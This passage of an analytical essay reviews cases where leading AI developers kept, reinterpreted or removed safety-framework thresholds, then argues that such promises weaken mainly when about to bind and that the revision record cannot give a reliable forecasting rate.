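| xAI's draft cyber thresholds | Grok 4 | They were missing from the final framework |
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI said it did not apply |
| OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI read the rule narrowly |
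| Anthropic's lower AI research threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic removed it two weeks after saying the model was below it |
| OpenAI's Critical rule for cyberattacks | Astra | OpenAI largely served its purpose |

The developers largely honoured two of the six and removed, reinterpreted or set aside the other four. The Astra case came just after a serious incident. These are disputed cases that drew attention, so the share doesn't show how often developers keep their rules in general. Anthropic also had a fair argument that its sabotage threshold covered some of what it removed. But if the frameworks were simply loosening at a steady rate, the changes would not be concentrated in the rules that were about to apply.

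The choice between the two patterns greatly affects a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten promises, each with a 60% chance of weakening in a year when it is about to bind and a 5% chance in any other year. If two are about to bind this year, the expected number that weaken is 1.6. A forecaster who treats this as a 16% annual decay rate will expect about the same number next year, but if six promises are about to bind then, the expected number is 3.8.

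The average also doesn't show which promises survive. In the first year, 84% of all promises are expected to remain, but only 40% of those about to bind, which are the ones that would have changed what the developer did. Suppose an accident cuts the chance of weakening from 60% to 20% for promises about to bind. Even if there are six such promises, the expected number of weakened promises falls to 1.4, so the framework would look stable in the year when people are most frightened.

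A forecaster who accepts the second pattern will learn less from counting revisions than from asking which promise the next model will trigger, how hard that promise would be to keep, and how close the nearest rival is. A company's good record on promises that never applied is weak evidence of how it will make its next hard decision. A strict new rule adopted after an accident is real evidence of caution, but it may weaken once memory of the accident fades.

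The reversal began in August 2026 and was less than four months old in early December, so it could be a lasting change or a temporary reaction. It would help to know whether OpenAI's rewritten framework will require the structured safety documentation that the company called for in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It would also help to know whether Anthropic will extend its delay, which Amodei has said he will do if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

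### Why the record cannot give a reliable rate

By early December 2026, the five leading developers had loosened their safety frameworks eight times. Their frameworks had been public for a combined total of about 12 years, so the average rate was about 0.65 loosenings per developer per year. Even if the eight revisions were independent and the underlying rate constant, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.3. That range corresponds to a typical gap of anywhere from nine months to more than three years between one developer's loosenings.

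The revisions were not independent. Four of the eight added or widened a provision about competitors, all within a year. If that was one idea spreading through the industry, the record contains closer to five separate events, which widens the interval further. In the other direction, a single incident in July 2026 affected how several companies behaved. The five developers read each other's policies, hire each other's staff and answer each other's essays, so they provide much less information than five unconnected companies would.

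Half of the eight revisions also came from Anthropic, which revises its policy often and usually publishes a detailed changelog, so any loosening is easy to spot. A rate based on this record would mostly describe Anthropic, and it would make the company look worse for being open.

Conditions also changed over this period. In 2023 the thresholds described models that nobody had built. By late 2026 developers had reached several of those thresholds, three laws referred to the frameworks, and Anthropic had public shareholders. A rate estimated over those years averages over situations that may never recur. The evidence can support a judgement that competition contributed to the loosening and that promises are weakest when they are about to constrain developers, but it can't support an estimate of how many promises will survive the next three years.
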